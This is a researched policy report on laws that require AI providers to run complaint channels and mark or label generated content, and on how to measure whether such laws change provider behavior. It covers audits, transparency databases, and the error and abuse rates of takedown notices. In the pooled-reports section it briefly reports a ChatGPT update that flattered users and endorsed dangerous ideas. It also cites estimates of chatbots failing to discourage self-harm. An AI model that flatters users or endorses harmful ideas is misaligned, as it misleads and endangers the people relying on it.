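# Do Mandated Complaint Channels and Labeling Change What AI Providers Do?

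## What complaint and labeling mandates require

A complaint mandate requires a company to accept and handle reports of harmful or unlawful material. A labeling mandate requires a company to disclose that a picture, recording or text came from an AI system. Legislatures wrote the older complaint mandates for platforms, which are online services that store or show material their users post. The United States has had one for copyright since 1998. Governments have since extended both kinds of rule to AI providers, the companies that offer generative AI systems to the public. China has required these companies to run a complaint channel since August 2023. Requirements to mark AI output took effect there in September 2025, and in the European Union and California in August 2026.

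A complaint channel is the form, button or address through which people report harmful material or output, together with the process for handling those reports. A platform can respond to a report by deleting the item it hosts, but an AI provider runs a model that produced the item on request, often for one person in a private session, and deleting that copy does not stop the model from producing another. Most complaint law developed around platforms, so what each statute can require of an AI provider depends a good deal on its exact wording.

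### How a platform handles one notice

Suppose a pharmacist in Lyon finds a photorealistic picture of herself in handcuffs on an image-sharing platform. Someone made it with an image generator and posted it with a false story about stolen opioids. Her complaint falls under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online services. The article applies to hosting services, which store user-provided information at the user's request.

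According to *Article 16 Notice and action mechanisms*, an unofficial edition of the article with commentary, the reporting form must let someone reporting a picture give a reasoned explanation of why it is illegal, its exact location (normally a web address), their name and email, and a statement that they believe in good faith that all this is accurate. A complaint that identifies specific material and asks for its removal in this way is called a notice.

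The platform then checks whether the notice is complete. Under Article 16, a notice gives a platform "actual knowledge" of illegal content only if a diligent company could recognize the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. Once the platform has that knowledge, it must act promptly or lose its exemption from liability for what the user posted. A bare statement that the picture violates her rights will not establish actual knowledge. A notice explaining that no arrest took place, and why French law treats the post as defamation, is more likely to do so, though defamation is harder to recognize on sight than an abuse image.

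A moderator, software or both then make the decision. Article 16 requires timely and objective handling but sets no deadline in hours. The platform must confirm receipt, tell the pharmacist what it decided, and disclose any automation it used to decide.

If a hosting service removes a picture, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to send the uploader a statement of reasons, which sets out the restriction, the facts and the legal or contractual ground, and explains how to contest the decision. Under Article 20, the uploader has at least six months to appeal to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the appeal. A person who reported the picture has the same right if the platform leaves it up. Either of them can also go to a certified outside dispute body under Article 21, but its decision does not bind the platform. Articles 20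 and 21 cover only online platforms, the hosting services that spread users' material to the public, and small firms are exempt from both.

At least once a year, the platform publishes a report on how many notices it received, what it did about them and how long it took.

### Four takedown laws and what a breach costs

Notice-and-takedown rules require a platform to act on specific material once someone tells it the material is unlawful, or else lose legal protection or face a penalty. Section 512 of the US copyright act, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), became the model for these rules. A hosting service is not liable for damages for its users' infringements if it removes material promptly after a valid notice and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the service then restores the material after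 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. A service that ignores notices loses its protection and faces ordinary copyright damages, which can reach $150,000 per work when the infringement is wilful, but no regulator fines it.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), in full effect from January 2018, required social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful posts generally within seven days. A network that failed to run a proper complaint procedure risked a fine of up to €50 million. Germany repealed most of the law in May 2024, after the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) had superseded it.

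The DSA has no fixed deadlines of that sort. Its fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The European Commission is slow to impose them. It placed the shopping site Temu in the strictest tier of the DSA in May 2024, opened proceedings that October, issued preliminary findings in July 2025 and imposed a €200 million fine in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The fine was for failing to assess the risks from illegal products, not for mishandling any one notice.

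The US Take It Down Act covers only intimate images published without the consent of the person they show, including fakes made with AI. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began to enforce the Act's removal rules against platforms on 19 May 2026. A platform must remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, or face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). The Act shields a platform that removes an image in good faith, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2026). The Act has no counter-notice step for the uploader, so a platform in doubt has a financial reason to remove the image. The Act would not cover the picture of the pharmacist in handcuffs, because it is not intimate.

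### Marking, label and detector

Labeling laws apply to the same picture at an earlier point, when the image generator produced it. The AI provider could have marked the file then by adding a signal that software can read and people do not notice. The mark can be metadata, which is information stored alongside the image that records the provider and the date, or an invisible watermark, which is a faint pattern in the pixels. A screenshot loses the metadata but is more likely to preserve a watermark.

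A label is a visible notice, such as the words "made with AI" across a corner of the picture or under the post. It is meant for the pharmacist's customers, who might otherwise believe the story. A detector is a tool that lets the public check whether a given provider's system made a piece of content. The pharmacist could upload the picture to one and learn which company's generator to complain about. Labels and detectors both often depend on marking. A platform can read the mark and add a label automatically, and the mark may be the only thing a detector can detect. A negative result proves little, because another company's generator may have made the picture or the mark may have been lost before the picture reached the pharmacist.

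### What the marking laws require of AI providers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark their output. It requires deployers, meaning people and organizations that use an AI system professionally, to label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. The labeling duty began on 2 August 2026. The marking duty began the same day for systems that reached the market on or after that date, and on 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The later date came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

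Article 50 does not specify a marking technique, so the Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026) and generally calls for several layers of marking at once. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), signing makes enforcement more predictable because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Authorities may also treat adherence as a reason to lower a fine, though signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Reed Smith also notes that the Commission's final guidelines of 20 July exempt translations, source code and short outputs from the marking duty.

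California's AI Transparency Act binds providers whose generative systems have more than one million monthly visitors or users. *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* (2024), the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, sets a start date of 1 January 2026, but a later bill, AB 853, moved it to 2 August 2026. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance is a separate violation. At one violation a day, ignoring the law for a year would cost about $1.8 million. A large provider would risk far more under a law that fines 3% of turnover, which is €300 million for a company that earns €10 billion.

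China's labeling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. As translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), they impose duties on generators, platforms, app stores and users. They set no penalties of their own and leave punishment to other laws.

| | EU, Article 50 | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Audio, images, video, text | Audio, images, video | Audio, images, video, text, virtual scenes |
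| Marking | Provider must add it | Provider must add it, with its name, the system version, the time and an identifier | Provider must write it into the metadata; the measures encourage watermarks |
| Label | Deployer must label deepfakes and public-interest text | Provider must offer users the option | Provider must add one for listed kinds of service; platforms must add one to posts they identify |
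| Detector | The voluntary code covers detection | Provider must offer one to the public, free | No duty to offer one to the public |

The EU, California and China would each treat the fake arrest picture differently. In the EU the generator's owner must mark it, but a person who made it privately is not a deployer and does not have to label it. Reed Smith notes that the platform is not a deployer either, as long as it only passes on what others made. So the picture can lawfully circulate in the EU with a hidden mark and no visible label. In California the person who made it could decline the visible label, but the hidden mark and the free detector would remain. In China the platform must look for the mark and, if it finds one, put a notice around the post. If the mark is missing but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must warn viewers that the picture is suspected to be synthetic.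 A user in China can still ask the provider for a copy without a visible label, but the provider must then keep logs for at least six months.

None of these marking rules gives the pharmacist a way to complain to the AI provider about the picture. California's law requires providers to collect user feedback, but only on how well the detector works. The clearest complaint duty is in China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 15 requires a provider to set up a convenient channel for complaints, publish its procedure and time limits, handle complaints promptly and report back on the result. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and inform the authorities. An earlier draft gave providers three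 months to prevent a repeat through retraining, but the final text dropped that limit. Other Chinese statutes set the penalties, and where they don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction or, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### Where platform law stops short of a generator

Outside China, a person with a complaint about generated output has to rely on laws written for platforms, which may not apply. The Take It Down Act mostly does not cover AI generators. According to Inside Privacy, it covers services open to the public that either primarily provide a forum for user-generated content or make nonconsensual intimate images available in the regular course of business. A generator that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it is not such a forum. If that person posts the picture, the duty to remove it falls on the site where it appears. A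 generator with a public gallery comes closer to the definition, and the second part might cover a "nudify" app whose whole business is such images. Even then, the duty applies to published copies, and a service can meet it without changing the model.

The EU's rule for this one category is more direct because it applies to the AI system itself, whether or not a victim has sent a notice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Digital Omnibus prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the grace period ends on 2 December 2026.

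For other kinds of harm in Europe, much depends on how the DSA applies to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a category that starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web to answer queries. The designation requires OpenAI to assess systemic risks such as illegal content and harm to minors every year, take measures to reduce them, undergo independent audits, and give outside researchers access to data.

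Published accounts disagree about when these duties start. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives a deadline of four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land gives the end of December 2026. Hajdari also reports four months but gives the end of November, as does MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), a summary posted on the morning of the announcement. Four months from 31 August is 31 December, so the November date is a month too early and the other two dates are effectively the same. As of early December 2026, the additional duties do not yet bind OpenAI.

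Designation as a search engine does not settle whether Article 16 covers what ChatGPT writes, because the article's notice procedure applies to hosting services and designation adds different duties. The main obstacle to coverage, as Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo explain in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), is that the user provides only the prompt and the system generates the answer, so the answer is hard to describe as information that a user supplied for storage. Jacob Schaal and two co-authors are more favorable to coverage in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), because ChatGPT stores users' feedback and is to that extent a host. This seems a weak basis for a duty about answers, since the feedback and the answer are different information. Lorente and Gardhouse, in *Between Search and Platform* (2026), treat the service as a hybrid whose custom applications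 and lasting conversations resemble a platform.

The text of Article 16 very probably covers conversations that users publish through a shared link and custom versions of ChatGPT that they offer in OpenAI's public store, because OpenAI stores both at the user's request. It probably doesn't cover an answer that appears only in a private chat, which also has no public address for a notice to point to. The Commission could still reach private chats through OpenAI's duty to assess risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" covered by that duty. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* gives the designation a narrower reading, under which a request for the names of candidates in a local election should be covered but a conversation about whom to vote for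 may not be.

Complainants may still benefit when a service falls outside Article 16. Hosts covered by the article are also exempt from liability for illegal content until they know about it. The Next Web points out that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its output is third-party material, and would have given OpenAI this exemption. If an answer is instead the company's own content, someone it defames may be able to sue without sending a notice first.

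OpenAI accepts notices in any case, and its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page links to a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes ChatGPT among the services whose notices it counts, but doesn't separate generated answers from uploads or shared links. According to its report for 2024, OpenAI may respond to violating content by closing an account, disabling a shared link, blocking a reported search result, removing a custom version of ChatGPT from the store or deleting a forum post. These actions affect accounts and stored items but don't change what the model will produce for the next person who asks.

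## How to measure whether a provider has changed its behavior

Anyone who asks whether a mandate worked has to choose among four possible changes, and each needs its own evidence.

| Level | What has changed | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The complaint channel or marking exists | A visit to the site, a test of the form, the provider's own description |
| 2 | The provider acts on valid complaints, or its outputs really carry the mark | Complaints of known validity followed to their outcome; checks on freshly made files |
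| 3 | Harmful outputs become rarer | The harmful share of all outputs, measured the same way before and after |
| 4 | Safety investment rises | Budgets or staff lists that separate prevention from complaint handling |

A provider can change at one of these levels without changing at the others. It can reduce harmful output with a better filter while ignoring the complaints it receives, or spend more on safety without improving it. Forecasters should therefore estimate a separate probability for each level.

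### A provider that passes only level 1

Fernhill is a hypothetical company whose image generator will make a police photograph of any named person. A new law gives it until March to open a complaint channel and label its images. By the deadline, the site has a "report this image" button and an automatic reply, and the generator adds metadata naming Fernhill to every file. An inspector who checks the site finds both measures in place.

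A contractor for Fernhill closes each complaint with a template letter. The download page compresses each image and strips out the metadata, so the saved file has no mark. Fake police photographs still make up 2 of every 1,000 images, the same as before the law. Fernhill moved two engineers off its filter team to set up the complaint desk, so it now spends less on prevention. It can still truthfully state in its first annual report that it received 12,000 complaints and answered all of them within an hour.

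Written policy is even weaker evidence of changed behavior. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores countries on the provisions in their official documents, but does not treat a documented commitment as proof of compliance.

### Why a count of complaints can rise

The number of complaints depends on how much people use a system, how often that use causes harm, and how often someone reports the harm. Suppose Fernhill's users make 10 million images a month, of which 20,000 are fake police photographs. If 1% of those fakes lead to a complaint, Fernhill receives 200 complaints. If a prominent new button raises that share to 5%, complaints rise to 1,000 with no change in harm. If Fernhill also improved its filters and halved the number of fakes, it would receive 500 complaints, two and a half times the original 200. A company that hid its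 complaint form could receive fewer complaints even as harm increased.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate these factors in a worked example on chatbots and self-harm. They estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Bad responses rose by two thirds, but their share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%. The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports, had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, so press reports alone would have given a different impression.

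These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. OpenAI also measured its failure rates on conversations it described as challenging, so the true number of bad responses is probably lower. Mengesha and colleagues' model gives a probability of only 59% that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

A count can also rise because someone changed what it includes. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the US tip line for child sexual abuse material. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned pictures from the public web before training its models on them. After human review, Amazon found that 99.6% were false positives and that 4,376 files were real abuse material.

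For about six months, news coverage treated NCMEC's figures for early 2025 as a flood of AI-made images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* attributes the confusion partly to the reporting form, where companies ticked the same "Generative AI" box for AI-made images and for older images they had found in training data. NCMEC's later breakdown lists just over 7,000 reports in 2025 of users generating or possessing AI-made ones.

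### What companies publish about themselves

Companies' yearly transparency reports are the main regular source of data on notices, but the figures depend on each company's counting rules. In its EU report for 2025, OpenAI files each notice under the category the complainant chose, even where its reviewers found a different violation. It also counts warnings to users as suspensions of service when it acts on its own initiative, so a rise in these "suspensions" could consist entirely of warnings.

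Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* separates counts of this kind from measures that require a person to judge whether decisions were right. Precision is the share of removed items that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the company caught. Prevalence is the share of all content on the service, or of all content viewed there, that breaks the rules. Level 3 requires something like prevalence, which the DSA does not require companies to publish.

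Davy's example is the number of items Meta acted on for nudity and sexual content, which roughly doubled in one quarter of late 2024 to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of this content, Meta might have become better at finding it, or Meta might have begun removing innocent posts. Total appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, so at least some of the increase probably came from removing innocent posts. But many people never appeal, and no one can calculate from the published figures how much did.

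The EU also has a more detailed source, the DSA Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023. Platforms must send it a statement of reasons for each restriction they impose. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, counted 353 million records from eight social media platforms in the database's first 100 days. The records do not identify the posts, so outsiders can count the decisions but cannot check whether they were right.

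Platforms fill in these records themselves and also publish totals in their transparency reports, so the two sets of figures should agree. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares them for the second half of 2025. For actions prompted by ordinary users' notices, Snapchat had 1,755,538 in the database and 2,961 in its report. X reported 388,095 but had no matching records in the database. Facebook's figures were closer, with 186,213 in the database and 155,213 in its report. The comparison can't show which figure is correct or find actions that a platform left out of both.

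The database is also a poor count of AI-made posts, because X labeled almost all of its roughly 218,000 records "synthetic media" and TikTok never used that label.

Even accurate records would reveal little about an AI provider. A platform files a record only when it restricts something, so the database omits every complaint the platform rejected. A provider that retrains its model to refuse a request has restricted no post, so it has nothing to file. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues examined the database's design and 3.52 billion records in *Big data, small answers* (2025). They concluded that the database lacks key data for monitoring the spread of illegal content even on platforms.

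### Evidence from outside the company

In an audit test, researchers send complaints they know to be valid, or generate files and check them for the mark. Audits are the best evidence for level 2 because researchers know how many attempts they made and can see how many succeeded, but they can record only what an outsider sees. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, counted OpenAI's replies to its complaints in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Such a test would count a polite reply as a success even if the provider did nothing else, and would record a failure if the provider fixed the model without replying.

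An auditor can also test for level 3 by sending the same prompts before and after a mandate and counting the harmful outputs. This measures what a system produces when someone tries to elicit harmful outputs, which may differ from what ordinary users receive.

Harmful output may fall for reasons unrelated to the law, such as the release of a new model. A before-and-after study with a comparison group subtracts the change among similar users or companies that the law did not cover. If harmful outputs fall from 20 to 12 per 10,000 under a mandate, and from 20 to 15 in the comparison group, the estimated effect is a reduction of 3 per 10,000 rather than 8.

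*Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) applies this method to Parler, a social network that tightened its rules, and finds that toxic posts, threats and insults fell significantly. Parler introduced the new rules when it returned from a period offline, so the estimate may include the effect of the interruption.

Comparing places with and without a law is harder with AI providers because a large one may run the same model worldwide. If an EU law leads it to retrain that model, harmful output falls in Brazil as well, so comparing the EU with Brazil would show no effect even though the law had worked. The method suits filters that a provider applies only to users in the EU.

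None of these sources measures safety investment well. The EU's reporting template asks for the number of human moderators, but moderators mostly process material that already exists. The figures can also be wrong. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci found, for example, that X had reported more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total.

### Proposals for harm reports and pooled complaints

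Some AI providers already have to report serious incidents to authorities. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines under the EU's AI Act as 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 covers events such as catastrophic harm or loss of control of a model. Neither law requires the reports to be published, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and most everyday complaints would fall outside both.

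Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a broader duty in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the AI Act was still a draft. For each category of harmful output, a provider would publish how it defines and detects the harm, how often users encountered it, and an analysis of how well its filters and enforcement work. They argue that this is manageable because a company can estimate rates from a small sample, using software to pick out conversations for a person to judge.

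Random samples of users can measure how often fairly common events occur. OpenAI has stated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A random sample of 100,000 users would contain about 150 of them, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.13% and 0.18%. But if a harm affects one user in a million, about nine in ten samples of that size would contain no cases. The provider would also be assessing its own conduct, so outsiders would need some way to check the sample.

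*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting anyone report a bad experience with a particular AI system. An administrator would pool the reports, look for patterns and act when a pattern met a set condition. The paper contrasts two US schemes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from the database as a whole. Health agencies pool reports of vaccine side effects and check whether any are reported unusually often, and have discovered real side effects that way.

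Pooled reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to sample for. In April 2025, users complained publicly that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and endorse dangerous ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

A provider that runs the complaint scheme can fix its own model but may ignore what the reports reveal. An outside body can pressure the provider but has to rely on it to make the fix. Pooled reports don't give a rate unless someone publishes how much people use the system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calls for better reporting of exposure.

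### What a small audit can tell a forecaster

Much of the direct evidence on complaints and marking comes from small audits. CCDH received 1 reply to 20 complaints. In an audit by Qiwei and colleagues (2024), none of 25 deepfake reports succeeded. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that 6 of 13 AI providers had a public detector.

When 0 of 25 trials succeed, an exact 95% interval gives the true success rates reasonably compatible with that result. It excludes any rate that would produce a result that low, or one that high, less than 2.5% of the time. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 25 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^25. This equals 2.5% when *p* is 13.7%, which is the interval's upper limit.

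For 1 in 20, the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of no success or one success is 2.5%:

(1 − *p*)^20 + 20*p*(1 − *p*)^19 = 0.025, which gives *p* = 24.9%.

The lower limit is the rate at which the chance of at least one success is 2.5%, and comes to 0.13%.

| Audit | Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to complaints about ChatGPT | 1 in 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
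| Successful deepfake reports | 0 in 25 | 0% | 0% to 14% |
| AI providers with a public detector | 6 in 13 | 46% | 19% to 75% |

Despite their size, the first two results make it very unlikely that the company acted on most complaints of the kind tested. The detector result is compatible with any share of providers from a fifth to three quarters.

These intervals account only for chance. CCDH sent its 20 complaints from one account on one day, and if OpenAI handled them as a batch, they amount to far fewer than 20 independent trials. For a question about the 13 companies Indicator studied, the answer is 6, with no interval. The interval matters when a forecaster extends the result to other providers, but it assumes a random sample, and Indicator chose large and prominent companies.

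A forecaster can turn an audit into a forecast by assuming, before seeing the results, that every true rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is then (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 9% after 1 success in 20 attempts, 4% after 0 in 25 and 47% after 6 in 13. A forecaster who knows how similar companies behave should start from that knowledge instead, and it will change the forecast considerably when the audit is this small.

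The same method shows how much two audits can differ by chance. If OpenAI changed nothing and CCDH sent another 20 complaints, there would be about a 26% chance of no replies and a 16% chance of four or more. An increase from one reply to four after a new law took effect would therefore be weak evidence that the law had any effect. If 400 independent complaints received 20 replies, the observed rate would still be 5%, but the interval would narrow to about 3% to 8%, and a later rise to 20% would be hard to attribute to chance.

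## How many complaints arrive and how many are valid

Before a mandate starts, there are no complaints to audit, so forecasters have to use rates from existing channels. Copyright notices provide the longest record. Their volume depends heavily on how easy they are to send, and the share that are valid depends on who sends them.

### The growth of automated notices

Google received only 734 copyright notices between March 2002 and August 2005, according to a research review by Erickson and Kretschmer. People wrote and sent most of them individually. From about 2009, large copyright owners and their agents turned to software that searches the web for likely copies and sends notices automatically. Google's yearly total was around 250,000 in 2010 and reached a billion in 2016, then began to fall around 2017, according to Slashdot's *Google Asked To Remove 10 Billion 'Pirate' Search Results*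 and TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. In 2025, however, it passed five billion, or about 14 million a day.

Part of this growth comes from a change of unit. The figure of 734 is for notices, while the recent totals are for web addresses, and one notice can list hundreds of addresses. The notices in a 2013 collection of 288,675 listed an average of 375 addresses each.

Google coped with the volume by adding web forms, bulk submission and a program for trusted senders. Each made notices easier to send, so more arrived. By 2025 a single firm, Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, accounted for 3.2 billion of the reported addresses. About 35% of all addresses reported that year were not in Google's search index when the notices arrived, partly because the senders' software predicts where pirate sites will move next. Google blocks those addresses in advance.

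The number of requests varies widely among other services. Microsoft received requests to remove 254.7 million addresses from its Bing search engine in the first half of 2026. Three US researchers found in a 2016 study that most of the companies they interviewed received few notices and still had people read them. Size alone does not predict how many requests arrive. In the same six months of 2013, Google's image search received about 33,000 requests and its web search received 108 million.

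Software can't search an AI provider's private chats because they have no public web addresses. But a music publisher's agent could send the chatbot thousands of prompts and report every answer that reproduces a client's lyrics. If a mandate lets organizations complain about outputs they prompted themselves, a forecast should include a small chance of far more complaints than ordinary users would file.

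### Errors in the Lumen archive

Lumen is a public archive in which Google and a few other companies deposit the takedown notices they receive. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from the 108.3 million that Lumen received between May and October 2013. Each request is one claim against one item. For each request, the researchers and a team of trained law students compared the work named with the material targeted and recorded any visible problem.

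The researchers classed 28.4% of the requests as questionable, meaning that a person should have reviewed them more closely before anyone acted. The largest group, 15.4% of the sample, may not have met the basic legal requirements for a notice. Usually these requests did not clearly identify the copyrighted work or the material to be removed, often because the address led to a page of search results. Another 7.3% targeted material that might qualify as fair use, the US exception that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism, and 2.3% concerned something other than copyright.

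In 4.2% of requests, the targeted material plainly did not match the work. At that rate, the archive received about 4.5 million mismatched requests in six months. One request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted the film "The House of Usher", and another for the television series "Girls" targeted an episode of "New Girl".

The researchers separately sampled 1,732 requests to Google's image search, where individuals and small businesses sent most of the notices. Of these requests, 70.2% were questionable. One woman in Sweden, identified in the study as Ella Miller, sent 52.9% of the sample, and none of her requests concerned copyright. Most targeted written posts that she considered defamatory, harassing or threatening. Without her requests, the questionable share falls to 36.8%. Six other senders account for more than half of the remaining requests, so this lower figure also depends largely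 on a few senders.

Miller used a copyright form because it could get things removed. An AI provider that opens a complaint channel for one kind of harm will probably also receive complaints about billing, politics and private quarrels.

### How far the error rates apply elsewhere

A blog post at Nova Southeastern University, *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, objects that the archive consists almost entirely of notices to one company. Google did receive 99.4% of them, and Urban and colleagues warn against extending their results to all notices. The post also points out that Google helped fund the research. The researchers disclosed this and state that no funder directed the work or saw the results before publication.

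The blog's complaint about sample size is weaker, because a random sample of 1,826 gives a margin of error of about two percentage points however large the archive is. Its strongest objection is that the study groups clerical errors with more serious faults. A notice counted as questionable for a vague address may still concern a real infringement. But the researchers gave senders the benefit of the doubt when the targeted page had disappeared, and Google withheld some of the requests it had rejected from the archive. Both choices make the error rate look lower. In the later peer-reviewed version, *Takedown in two worlds* (2017) by Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, the questionable share of the main sample is 31%.

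The study shows that professional senders with well-designed forms still target the wrong material about 4% of the time, and that more than a quarter of their requests need a closer look. It therefore doesn't support the claim that 30% of all complaints are false. The image-search results suggest that problems are more common in requests from individuals, whose disputes are more varied and who seldom know the law.

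Companies' acceptance rates are much higher, but they record what the companies did with requests, not whether the requests were valid. A company that removes material without checking it will report a high acceptance rate. Microsoft accepted 99.71% of the addresses in its Bing figures, which cover only requests that already met the formal requirements. Google took no action on about 3% of the addresses reported in 2025.

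### Abusive notices

An abusive notice is one the sender knows is unfounded. YouTube publishes the best figures on such notices because it offers several copyright tools and reports the results for each. The table shows what happened to removal requests between July and December 2023.

| Tool | Who can use it | Abusive | Otherwise invalid | Video removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone | 6.17% | 6.48% | 86.30% |
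| Copyright Match Tool | Over 3 million channels | 0.96% | 4.04% | 94.93% |
| Enterprise Webform | Approved large-scale rights holders and their agents | 0.00% | 1.34% | 98.60% |

YouTube counts a request as abusive when its reviewers judge that the sender probably lied about ownership. The last column includes any lies the reviewers missed, so the true rate of abuse may be higher. The rate for the public form was 8.6% in 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day*, and still above 6% in 2025.

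People abuse the restricted tools less because YouTube chooses who may use them and can withdraw access. A channel that the law opens to everyone lacks these controls, so the public form is the better guide to what an AI provider would receive.

Competitors have a motive to file false complaints. In its *Complaint* (2023), Google accused two men in Vietnam of using at least 65 accounts to report more than 117,000 web pages, mainly those of rival T-shirt sellers. The men allegedly posed as Amazon, Elon Musk and several sports teams. Google removed many of the pages before it discovered the scheme. One retailer lost over $5 million in sales during the 2022 holiday season, and Google lost between $2 million and $3 million in advertising revenue from that retailer. According to Google, an account linked to one of the men posted a YouTube video explaining the method.

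Other senders want to protect a reputation or silence a critic. YouTube describes companies that use its copyright form against criticism of their products, political actors who use it against opponents, and "reputation managers" who use it against allegedly defamatory videos. In 2004 a US court found that Diebold, a maker of voting machines, had knowingly misrepresented its copyright claims to suppress embarrassing material. Ella Miller's requests were invalid, but they were abusive in this sense only if she knew that copyright law gave her no claim.

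False claims can also earn money directly. US prosecutors indicted two men in 2021 for allegedly taking millions of dollars in advertising revenue by posing as the owners of music on YouTube. False claims can also be used for extortion, because three copyright strikes close a YouTube account. In 2019 YouTube sued Christopher Brady, accusing him of filing false notices against video-game channels and demanding payment to withdraw them. Brady settled for $25,000 and apologized. A user who contests a notice must give the sender a name and address, and one company told Urban and colleagues of allegedly abusive ex-husbands who reported their former wives' pictures to learn where the women lived.

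Reputation cleaning is probably the motive for false complaints that carries over most easily to AI providers. A man with a fraud conviction could report a chatbot's accurate account of it as false and ask the provider to block answers about him. A newspaper that had published the same facts on a platform could defend its article, but a private chat has no author to object, and users who later ask about the man won't know that anything is missing. Competitors and extortionists have less to gain from complaining about one private answer, but they could still target public items such as a rival's custom chatbot.

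### Why false notices rarely have consequences

US law lets a person or company injured by a false copyright notice sue the sender, but only if the sender knowingly misrepresented something important. Courts have held that a sender needs only an honest belief in the claim, even an unreasonable one. In 2016 a federal appeals court added that senders must consider fair use before sending a notice, but it still judged them only on what they believed. Senders risk perjury if they falsely state that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner, but not if they wrongly claim that the material infringes.

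The financial incentives also favor the sender. A copyright owner can seek up to $150,000 for each work infringed, while the victim of a false notice can recover only losses they can prove. Most victims would spend more on a lawyer than they could hope to win.

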